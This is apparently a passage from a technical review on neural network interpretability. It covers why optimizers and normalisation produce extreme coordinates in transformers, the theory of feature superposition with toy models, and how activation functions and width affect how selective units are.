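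Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested the residual stream directly. They trained a transformer with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale them weight by weight. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

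The comparison is strong evidence that the choice of optimizer matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the rescaling. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, and the two optimizers may have found different solutions for other reasons. Caples and Neuhaus do not explain how Adam's separate steps produce extreme coordinates, which they list as an open question.

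A better control is to keep Adam and change only the coordinates in which it works. Kaul and colleagues did this with an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It rotates the gradient, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million weights, most of them for 40,000 steps and those using gradient descent for eight times as long. All the models in this table used a modified attention function:

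| Optimizer | Normalisation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared factor | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (rescales like Adam, without averaging the gradient) | One shared factor | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One shared factor | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent | One shared factor | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared factor | 3.0 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one factor per coordinate | 230.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one factor per coordinate | 380.9 |
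| Adam | LayerNorm | 244.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 |

With one shared normalisation factor, rotating Adam's coordinates removed the extreme values and hardly affected how well the model predicted text. This is the clearest evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes is a cause of these values. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, OrthoAdam and the modified attention function together reduced kurtosis for tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0.

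### Normalisation as a rival cause

The last four rows of the table suggest that Adam is not the only cause. When each coordinate had its own normalisation factor, rotating Adam's coordinates did not remove the extreme values, and with RMSNorm, kurtosis was even higher with the rotation. Such factors can apparently sustain special axes on their own. Elhage and colleagues had found that special axes also remained under rotation-symmetric normalisation, but their models still used ordinary Adam. The two results are consistent if either ordinary Adam or per-coordinate normalisation is enough to sustain special axes.

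Attention also plays a part. Its softmax function forces the weights that each token gives to itself and earlier tokens to add up to 1, so a component with nothing useful to attend to often puts most of its weight on the first token. Kaul and colleagues' modified function lets the total fall below 1. In a longer run with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 for later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 for the first token.

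Softmax has no direct connection with the stream's axes, because attention scores do not change when the stream rotates. Its influence may come from its interaction with Adam. In small transformers, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that replacing either softmax or Adam prevented the first token's stream vector from growing unusually long. The proposed explanation is that the gradient driving this growth shrinks over time, but Adam rescales it into steps of constant size. This could explain why the vector becomes long, but not why its largest values stay on a few axes even with OrthoAdam.

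In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed normalisation of the stream. To keep training stable, they reduced the size of each layer's contribution and normalised only the vectors that attention compares. When they trained models with 7 billion weights using a version of Adam, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard transformer but peaked below 10 in the modified one, and the two predicted equally well. Their measure of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

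This is strong evidence that normalisation contributes, yet rotation-symmetric normalisation cannot single out particular axes. He and colleagues' analysis suggests how it could still matter. In standard transformers, the layer with the most extreme coordinates also had the most similar activation vectors across different inputs. Suppose a layer with four coordinates represents every input with the same vector. This could be (2, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 1), which differ only by a rotation. On He and colleagues' measure, the kurtosis is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Similar vectors therefore allow extreme coordinates but do not guarantee them, and the optimizer can influence whether they appear.

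The experiments support this division of labour. He and colleagues trained language models with 125 million weights using AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and SOAP, which performs Adam's calculation in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. With the same learning rate, average kurtosis was:

| | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Stream normalisation removed | 12.0 | 1.2 |

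Changing either factor greatly reduced kurtosis, and changing both reduced it most. He and colleagues conclude that the extreme coordinates in large language models come from an interaction between normalisation and optimizers that rescale each weight separately. Increasing *ε*, which weakens this rescaling, also reduced kurtosis, but it slowed training in the model with 7 billion weights. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SOAP and Adam in a different kind of network.

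### Tests with Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once so that the update is equally strong in all directions. Singh shows that Muon, like gradient descent, commutes with rotations. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon to train a model with 1.4 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. They also used a single normalisation factor and added a learned transformation to the model's input encoding. Their model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam.

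Muon accounted for only part of the difference. According to the project's page, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), a model trained with Muon but without the other two changes still had an excess kurtosis of 361.35, so Muon alone reduced the figure by about 80%. This agrees with the evidence from Kaul and colleagues that factors for individual coordinates can keep certain axes special when the optimizer does not favour them.

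Changing the optimizer later appears to have less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam for adapting models to eight tasks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two and about the same on the other two.

Adam's dependence on the axes may also be part of why it works well. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of weight space, although some carefully chosen rotations preserved or improved its performance. Transformers can learn well without extreme coordinates in their residual streams, as the success of OrthoAdam and SOAP shows, but the choice of rotation can affect how well they train.

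## Why units still carry mixed meanings

An activation function can favour the axes of individual units, but ResNet-50 applies ReLU to each unit separately and still has a unit that responds to both lipsticks and wild boars. The most popular explanation for such units is feature superposition. When there are more useful features than a layer has dimensions, letting features share dimensions can sometimes reduce the total error. Whether it does depends largely on how often the features occur together.

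### Two features in one number

Suppose two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, are each on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0), independently of each other. A network must compress them into one number, *h*, and then reconstruct both. It could give them weights of +1 and −1 and use ReLU with no added constant:

*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

outputs: ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*)

| Features that are on | Probability | *h* | Outputs | Squared error |
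|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

This code recovers each feature when it occurs alone and loses both when they occur together, so its expected squared error is 2*p*². The network could instead store only the first feature and always output 0 for the second. That gives an error of 1 whenever the second feature is on, or *p* on average. Sharing therefore has the lower error when *p* is below one half:

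- With *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for storing one feature.
- With *p* = 0.8, the error is 1.28 for sharing and 0.8 for storing one feature.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses this example to show why sharing needs a nonlinear readout. A weighted sum of *h* and a constant leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the unexplained fraction is *p*/(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as the features become rarer.

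The threshold of one half comes from comparing only two codes. A third code gives both features a weight of 1/√2. Each output is 1/2 when one feature is on and 1 when both are on, so the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for *p* = 0.1 and 0.16 for *p* = 0.8. Equal weights have a lower error than both other codes when *p* is above one third. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, commenting on the work of Elhage and colleagues, found the same solution for features of varying strength that are both important and common. If the network can also add a constant to each output and rescale its weights, the threshold returns to one half. Opposite weights have the lowest error below it, and all three codes tie above it.

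### Ignoring, dedicating or sharing

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied the same problem with *n* features and *m* dimensions. Each feature *x*ᵢ is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The matrix *W* has one column per feature, which gives the feature's direction:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Training minimises the average of Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much errors on feature *i* count.

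Elhage and colleagues trained small neural networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

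Sparsity matters because each active feature produces a false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If only one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative false signals, and a slightly negative bias *b* removes small positive ones. If several features are active, their false signals can add up and become too large to remove. At high sparsity, this rarely happens because most inputs have at most one active feature. Without the final ReLU, the models never stored more features than they had dimensions.

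Many features in language are extremely sparse. Elhage and colleagues give the example of little-known people, including some of themselves, whom a language model has learned about even though they probably come up less than once in a million tokens. If *p* is one in a million in the two-feature example, sharing produces only 1/500,000 as much error as dropping a feature.

Even sparse features may not be stored together if one matters much less than the other. Suppose errors on the second of the two on/off features count only a tenth as much. Dropping it then gives a loss of 0.1*p*, while sharing gives a loss of 1.1*p*², so sharing is better than dropping only if *p* is below 1/11. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of two features and the importance of one of them, training ten one-dimensional models for each setting. The models ignored the second feature when it mattered little,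 gave it the whole dimension when it mattered much more than the first, and tended to store both when the features were sparse.

The switch between these outcomes was often abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a phase change in physics. The error curves of different codes cross, as 2*p*² and *p* do at *p* = 1/2, so a small change in the data can change which code has the lowest error. McGrath's exact solution for the version without *b* shows that some transitions are gradual.

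### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that training divides among features. They define the capacity of feature *i* as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *W*ᵢ is the feature's direction, and the sum includes *i* itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others, 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each feature in a pentagon. The total capacity across all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

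At the best allocation, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a partial share. The most important features get one full dimension, which is the maximum, and the least important get none. Partial shares are worthwhile only if each addition to a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. Otherwise, concentrating capacity on fewer features is better.

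Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a model that computes a weighted sum of squared features, Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², where *v*ᵢ is a feature's importance. The features are independent, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the same kurtosis *k*. The expected loss is:

(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (‖*W*ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The first term measures errors in the weight given to each feature, and the second penalises overlap. A higher kurtosis gives the first term more weight, so overlap becomes cheaper by comparison. If *k* is 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. If *k* is greater than 3, features share when

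2*λ*/(*k* − 1) < *v*ᵢ < *λ*

where *λ* is a threshold that falls as the layer gets more dimensions.

For example, suppose each feature is zero with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise equally likely to be 1/√*p* or −1/√*p*. Its kurtosis is 1/*p*, so features can share only if *p* is below one third. When *p* = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 22% and 100% of *λ*, while none share when *p* = 0.5.

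The two toy models agree on the broad pattern but not on exact boundaries. Kshitij Sachan replicated the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Thresholds such as one half or a kurtosis of 3 are therefore specific to particular models and cannot be applied directly to a trained language model.

### From shared directions to mixed units

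The theory so far concerns directions rather than units. The first model of Elhage and colleagues has no activation function on *h*, so nothing ties features to its axes, and rotating *h* does not change the features' capacities. To study units, they also applied ReLU to the hidden layer. They compressed ten features into five units, trained 1,000 models for each level of sparsity, and examined the best. Units tended to represent one feature each when features were dense, and more units became polysemantic as sparsity increased.

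Copying features does not require a hidden ReLU, however, and the models tended to find ways round it. Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that does require it, computing the absolute value of each feature:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Computing a feature's absolute value takes two units, so 40 units can handle 20 features without sharing. In a 40-unit network trained on 100 features, each unit represented a single feature when the features were dense. When the features were sparse, units responded to mixtures of features, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had units.

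At intermediate sparsity, the same layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic units, and the units for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. This could explain why ResNet-50 has both kinds in one layer, since its features may differ in importance and sparsity.

Many units also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a unit would look monosemantic in its strongest activations, but its weaker ones would reveal the mixture of features. Real units often show this pattern, which is another reason not to judge a unit only by the inputs that activate it most.

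### Mixed units without a shortage of dimensions

Polysemantic units can also form by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows this in networks that have enough units to give every feature its own. The networks learn to copy *n* features through *m* units, with a penalty on total activation. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the units. During training, its larger weights grow and its smaller ones shrink until a single unit represents it, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

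Two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with their largest weights on the same unit. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one is pushed off the unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU keeps the features apart, as in the two-feature example, and both remain. The expected number of such pairs is:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/(2*m*) ≈ *n*²/(4*m*)

With 256 features, the formula gives about 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 units and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte's experiments covered this range and roughly matched the formula. The expected number would fall below one only in a layer of over 16,000 units.

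Only one feature was active at a time in these experiments, so features could share a unit without interfering with each other. If features often occurred together, training would tend to separate them. The units could also take negative values, unlike ReLU units. The result proves that spare units do not guarantee monosemantic ones, but the formula may not apply to ordinary networks. Lecomte found that noise in the units' activations can have a similar effect to the penalty. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may also contribute. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it can cause networks to spread each feature redundantly over several units, which leaves units with mixed meanings.

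Another possibility is that the features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the units. Solinsky and Pakhomov regard polysemanticity as a basic consequence of changing coordinates, which activation functions counteract only in part. Some tasks even favour such mixtures. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

*xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²] / 4

The network's units could approximate the two squares, so each unit would respond to both *x* and *y*, even though there are only two features and the network could have any number of units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", the term Rigotti and colleagues used for monkeys' neurons that responded to combinations of pictures and tests.

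Features might also not be directions. For example, if a feature is present when exactly one of two units is on, no weighted sum of the units identifies it. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves, although it is unclear how common this is.

A network that memorises arbitrary items could give each item a binary number. Four on/off units can distinguish 16 items, with each unit on for eight items that may have nothing in common. Elhage and colleagues would count this as superposition because there are more items than units. But the code could equally be described as having four features, one for each binary digit, each with its own unit but no meaning to a person. The most extreme codes of this type need weights so large or so small that ordinary training is unlikely to find them.

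Finally, some apparent polysemanticity comes from the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a unit in a language model may seem to respond to several concepts because they share a word, such as "bank" for both the side of a river and a place to keep savings. Such a unit could be responding to the word itself.

Given these alternatives, a mixed unit does not prove feature superposition. Recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions would be stronger evidence. A shortage of units also does not determine how mixed they become. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer report that starting training with negative biases made toy models more monosemantic without increasing their loss, even when the models had fewer units than features.

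### Two meanings of superposition

Feature superposition is a way of storing features, whereas the superposition catastrophe from cognitive science is an ambiguity that arises when patterns are active together. The two-feature example involves both, because two features share one number and *h* is 0 whether both are on or neither is. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A ReLU readout perfectly recovers any feature that is active alone, but if all three are equally active, they cancel out and no readout can distinguish them from an empty input.

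Both literatures suggest that features that are often active together should get dedicated units, while features that are rarely active together can share units. This parallel is an interpretation, not an experimental finding. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate extreme superposition if it represents one item at a time, but must avoid superposition to represent all its items at once without interference. For instance, visual neurons may have to represent white noise, which contains every spatial frequency, whereas an animal can reach for only one of several distant targets at a time. Bowers and colleagues predicted something similar for lists of words, but Martin could not replicate their main result.

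The parallel breaks down in three places:

- **Units and dimensions:** The theory of feature superposition predicts when a feature gets its own dimension, which could be any direction. It becomes a unit only if something in the network favours the axes. The prediction of Bowers and colleagues is about units.
- **Shortage:** The superposition catastrophe does not require more items than units. It can occur with four items and four units, as with the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101.
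- **Correlation:** Features that always occur together with equal strength can share a unit at no cost, because nothing is lost by treating them as one.

Correlation is the most serious problem because it undermines the shared prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions. With fewer dimensions available, the models placed these features close together, and with fewer still, merged them. A mixture can work better even for independent features if they are common enough. In the two-feature example without added constants, equal weights outperformed a dedicated dimension at *p* = 0.8.

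In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlations in real text by training models like those of Elhage and colleagues to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. Overlap between the representations of correlated words could help rather than interfere. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so a signal from one is evidence for the other. The models arranged the months in a circle and grouped words with related meanings.

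This arrangement was more common in models with few dimensions or with weight decay, a training method that continually shrinks the weights. Prieto and colleagues explain that the squared weights must add up to about *d* to keep *d* features separate enough for ReLU to filter out interference, but can add up to only *m*, the number of dimensions, when the model exploits correlations between features. Their results don't change the basic account of superposition for rare, independent features, but that account is incomplete for language.

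In sparse autoencoders, frequent co-activation can have the opposite effect to the one the parallel predicts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that dictionary entries become polysemantic because features often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. An autoencoder that has to keep few entries active can use one entry instead of two for features that regularly appear together. The networks that autoencoders are used to interpret usually have no explicit limit on how many units can be active.

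### Storage and computation in trained networks

Large language models offer indirect evidence of feature superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note that these models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so if interference causes most of the error, doubling the number of dimensions should roughly halve the error. Their toy models followed this pattern when all the features were stored in overlapping directions. In four families of language models, the part of the loss that depended on width fell roughly as 1/*m*^0.91, close to the predicted 1/*m*.

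The match supports the theory without proving it, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis treats tokens as the features and examines the final layer, which converts the residual stream into predictions. It does not measure the intermediate layers or show what individual MLP units represent.

Liu and colleagues also changed the amount of superposition in their toy models without changing the data, by varying weight decay. With strong decay, the models dropped the less common features, and with weak decay they stored nearly every feature. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay encouraged correlated features to overlap. These findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues used independent features, which left no correlated features to overlap. The frequency and importance of features therefore do not fully determine how a network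 stores them.

It is harder to show that trained networks compute with more features than they have units. In a 2025 experiment by Braun and colleagues, 50 units appeared to compute ReLU for 100 separate features, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this apparent success to a flaw in the set-up. A noisy connection around the units mixed each feature with small amounts of the others, which changed the target the network had to match. The network's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

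Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the loss. The network computed only half of the 100 features with squared error, but handled all of them when errors were raised to the fourth power. The fourth power favours spreading errors out. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but under the fourth power the four smaller errors total only a quarter as much.

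In the resulting network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and 10 to 12 features shared each unit. Replacing the trained weights with a simple hand-designed version of the code raised the loss by only 10 to 20 percent. This is strong evidence that training can produce units that compute with many features at once, and that whether it does can depend on the choice of loss. The task matters too, because the earlier absolute-value models learned to share units under squared error. Language models use a different loss and far more varied features. Perturbation experiments cited in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) suggest that language models correct errors in individual features, which would help them compute despite interference.

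Theory also suggests that computing features in superposition is much more demanding than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for networks of fixed depth and numerical precision that must be able to perform any task in a certain family of logical tasks. If only a few features are active at a time, storing *d* features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *d*, but computing *d* outputs takes at least on the order of √(*d* log *d*) units. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, a million features would need about 20 dimensions to store and more than 4,000 units to compute. Features might therefore overlap much more in the residual stream than in the MLP units that process it.

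According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from feature superposition and how much from other causes. Toy models avoid this problem because researchers choose the features in advance. In a language model, researchers must first estimate the features, usually with sparse autoencoders, which can change the feature count by splitting or merging features.

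## Which architectures and training choices produce selective units

Rare features can share units with little interference. Developers have little control over how rare the features in their data are, but they do choose the network's architecture and how to train it. The cleanest way to test one of these choices is to train networks that differ only in that choice, then apply the same measure to their units. Few experiments do this, and some of those disagree because they measure different things.

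### SoLU and competition between units

An ordinary activation function gives the axes a special role, unlike a rotation-symmetric one, but it does not stop a layer from spreading a feature over many weakly active units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this with a function called SoLU, which makes the units in a layer compete. It multiplies each unit's total by its softmax:

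SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The softmax values are positive and add up to 1 across the layer, so a large total for one unit shrinks the outputs of the others. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many transformers use, multiplies each unit's total by a factor that depends only on that total.

SoLU turns the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which also has a length of 4, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 1. A feature on a single unit's axis therefore passes through almost unchanged, while the same feature spread evenly over four units loses three-quarters of its strength.

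Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm after SoLU, which brought performance to within about 5% of the baseline in terms of model size. But LayerNorm rescales a layer's vector to a standard size, so it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk. It also cancels the denominator of the softmax, because that denominator scales every unit by the same factor. The model's output would therefore be the same if the activation function were *x* exp(*x*), applied to each unit separately. The denominator changes only the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers interpreted.

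To test whether SoLU made units easier to interpret, the team trained pairs of language models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They took 60 units from each model. For each unit, raters from the team saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without being told which model the unit came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

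| Models | Ordinary activation function | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% interpretable | About 60% interpretable |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 240 units of each type in the four smaller sizes, a gap of 25 percentage points is nearly six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 9 points at 64 layers is only about one standard error, so it is compatible with no benefit or with one nearly as large as in the other models. Elhage and colleagues suggest that units in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

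*Softmax Linear Units* reports interpretability ratings for 60 units from a 16-layer model with an extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the 16-layer baseline and the 16-layer SoLU model, so the extra LayerNorm may account for part of the gain in interpretability.

Some features may have become harder to find. Elhage and colleagues suspect that features not aligned with any unit survive as small activations, which LayerNorm enlarges when no aligned feature is present. This would explain why LayerNorm restored the models' performance. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large.

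Raters could not detect hidden features of this kind because they saw only the strongest activations. This later made Elhage and colleagues more pessimistic about the ratings as a measure, particularly for designs that aim to make large activations monosemantic. Their experiment is good evidence that changing the activation function can make a unit's strongest activations easier to name, but much weaker evidence that the units have only one meaning.

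### Gated activation functions and clustered data

With artificial data, researchers know in advance which features matter. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on inputs of 60 numbers, each input drawn from one of 25 clusters. In cluster 3, for example, the third number is close to 1 and the rest of the first 25 are close to 0. The correct output is a function of the 28th number alone, such as a sine, assigned to that cluster. In general, number *c* identifies cluster *c*, and number 25 + *c* determines the output. The last ten numbers are irrelevant. The networks are not given cluster labels, so they have to learn both which cluster an input belongs to and which number determines the output.

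Each network had one hidden layer of 4,096 units and used one of four activation functions. ReLU and GELU act on one weighted sum per unit. In the gated functions ReGLU and SwiGLU, each unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through ReLU or a smooth version of it, and multiplies the result by the other. A gated unit can then use one sum to detect a cluster and the other to calculate an output.

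Abedsoltan and colleagues measured two properties. The specialisation score compares a unit's weights with the two input numbers that matter for a cluster:

*S* = length of the weight vector's part on those two numbers / length of the whole weight vector

A unit counted as specialised if its highest *S* over all clusters was at least 0.9. For example, a unit with weights of 3 and 4 on the two relevant numbers and one other nonzero weight, of 2, has *S* = 5/√29, or about 0.93. For gated units, both weight vectors had to align with the same cluster.

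The monosemanticity score measures how exclusively a specialised unit fires for its cluster:

*M* = mean squared activation in that cluster / sum of the mean squared activations in all clusters

A unit that fires equally in all 25 clusters has an *M* of 0.04.

A unit can be perfectly specialised without firing exclusively. Consider these two ReLU units for cluster 3:

- ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₂₈)
- ReLU(4*x*₃ + *x*₂₈ − 3)

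Both units have an *S* of 1. But *x*₂₈ varies in every cluster, so the unit without the constant fires for about half of the inputs from other clusters, and its *M* is only about 0.14. Subtracting 3 prevents the other unit from firing for nearly all of those inputs, so its *M* is about 0.99.

In the trained networks, "active" units are those that together account for 99.9% of the importance in the layer. The team calculated importance from the size of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

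| Activation function | Active units | Specialised (% of active) | Mean *M* of specialised units | Specialised units with *M* above 0.5 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 65.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 45.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 95.6% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 71.8% | 0.005 |

GELU had the largest share of specialised units, but they were the least exclusive. ReGLU's specialised units fired almost entirely for their own clusters. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of active units that were both specialised and mostly exclusive, which was about 42% for ReGLU, 41% for SwiGLU, 36% for GELU and 10% for ReLU. But ReLU had the largest number of such units, about 400 compared with 100 to 170 for the others, because many more of its units stayed active.

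The order also changed with the data. In two further tasks, Abedsoltan and colleagues used 50 clusters whose relevant directions did not line up with individual input numbers. The output depended on one direction per cluster in one task and three per cluster in the other.

| Activation function | Specialised, one direction | Mean *M*, one direction | Specialised, three directions | Mean *M*, three directions |
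|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 22% | 0.97 | 24% | 0.98 |
| GELU | 75% | 0.66 | 71% | 0.72 |
| ReGLU | 75% | 0.99 | 95% | 1.00 |
| SwiGLU | 40% | 0.66 | 63% | 0.59 |

ReGLU had the most exclusive units in all three tasks, and ReLU had the smallest share of specialised units. GELU no longer had its clear lead in specialisation. One possible reason ReLU and ReGLU units fired exclusively in the 50-cluster tasks is that ReLU outputs exactly zero below its threshold, while the smooth functions do not.

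All networks for a given task used the same data, and the three training runs for each activation function differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. The effect of the activation function on these networks is therefore fairly clear. However, the data favour specialisation because they come in well-separated clusters, each with its own rule. It is an open question whether the ranking would hold for language, where features overlap and co-occur.

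Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialisation must occur in a simplified version of the task, with ReLU units, very small starting weights and the same cubic curve for every cluster. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so each unit trains almost independently of the others. A unit turns towards directions that correlate with the correct output. With a cubic curve, this correlation is a sum of cubic terms, one per cluster, which favours concentrating the unit's weight on a single cluster. For example, if a unit splits its weight between two clusters in amounts *a* and *b*, with *a*² + *b*² = 1, then *a*³ + *b*³ is 1 when all the weight is on one cluster but 0.71 when it is evenly divided.

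A unit's random starting direction determines which cluster it aligns with. For 25 clusters, about 200 units are enough for a 99% chance that every cluster gets at least one. The proof covers only the alignment of weights early in training, so it does not guarantee that each unit fires only for its own cluster.

### Width and sparse activity in chess models

Chess is a middle ground between artificial data and ordinary text, because the board position provides a list of features to look for. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next character in records of chess games. For each property of the board, they found the unit in one MLP layer that best predicted it, by F1 score. The layer's coverage is the average of these best scores.

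Wider layers had higher coverage. Yang and colleagues fixed the residual stream at 512 dimensions and varied the MLP layers from 1,024 to 8,192 units, and the widest reached a coverage of 0.53. Widening only the MLP layers raised coverage more efficiently than widening the whole model. A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 entries, trained on a model with 2,048 units per MLP layer, had a coverage of 0.45.

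Superposition theory predicts this benefit of width, since fewer features have to share units in a wider layer. But coverage also tends to rise with width because it uses the best unit for each property, and the best of 8,192 units will usually beat the best of 1,024 even if the typical unit is no more selective. Randomly rotating each layer's activations and recalculating coverage would show how much of the gain comes from having more candidates.

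Yang and colleagues also compared activation functions in models with the same number of active parameters and nearly equal prediction error:

| Activation function | Coverage |
|---|---|
| GELU | 0.356 |
| ReLU | 0.312 |
| SoLU | 0.306 |
| GEGLU (a gated version of GELU) | 0.255 |

This order is nearly the reverse of what the earlier experiments might suggest, since SoLU and gating both reduced coverage. But the SoLU ratings estimated how many units have a common theme among the inputs that activate them most, whereas coverage depends only on the best unit for each board property. A layer could have many units with clear meanings that are not on the list of properties, and coverage would miss them. The gated functions also differ from each other, and Abedsoltan and colleagues found the most exclusive firing with ReGLU, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

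The evidence on sparse activity is mixed even within the chess study. In one set of experiments, using ReLU or keeping only the largest activations typically raised coverage, especially in larger models, although the sparsest models were not always the best. In the comparison above, however, ReLU did worse than GELU. In a model with several groups of units per layer, replacing GELU with ReLU reduced the average number of non-zero activations from about 4,091 to 166. This drop overstates the change in sparsity, because GELU outputs are almost never exactly zero even when they are negligible. Coverage barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.418, but a separate score for how well the board could be reconstructed from the units' activations rose from 0.734 to 0.829.

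### Mixture-of-experts models

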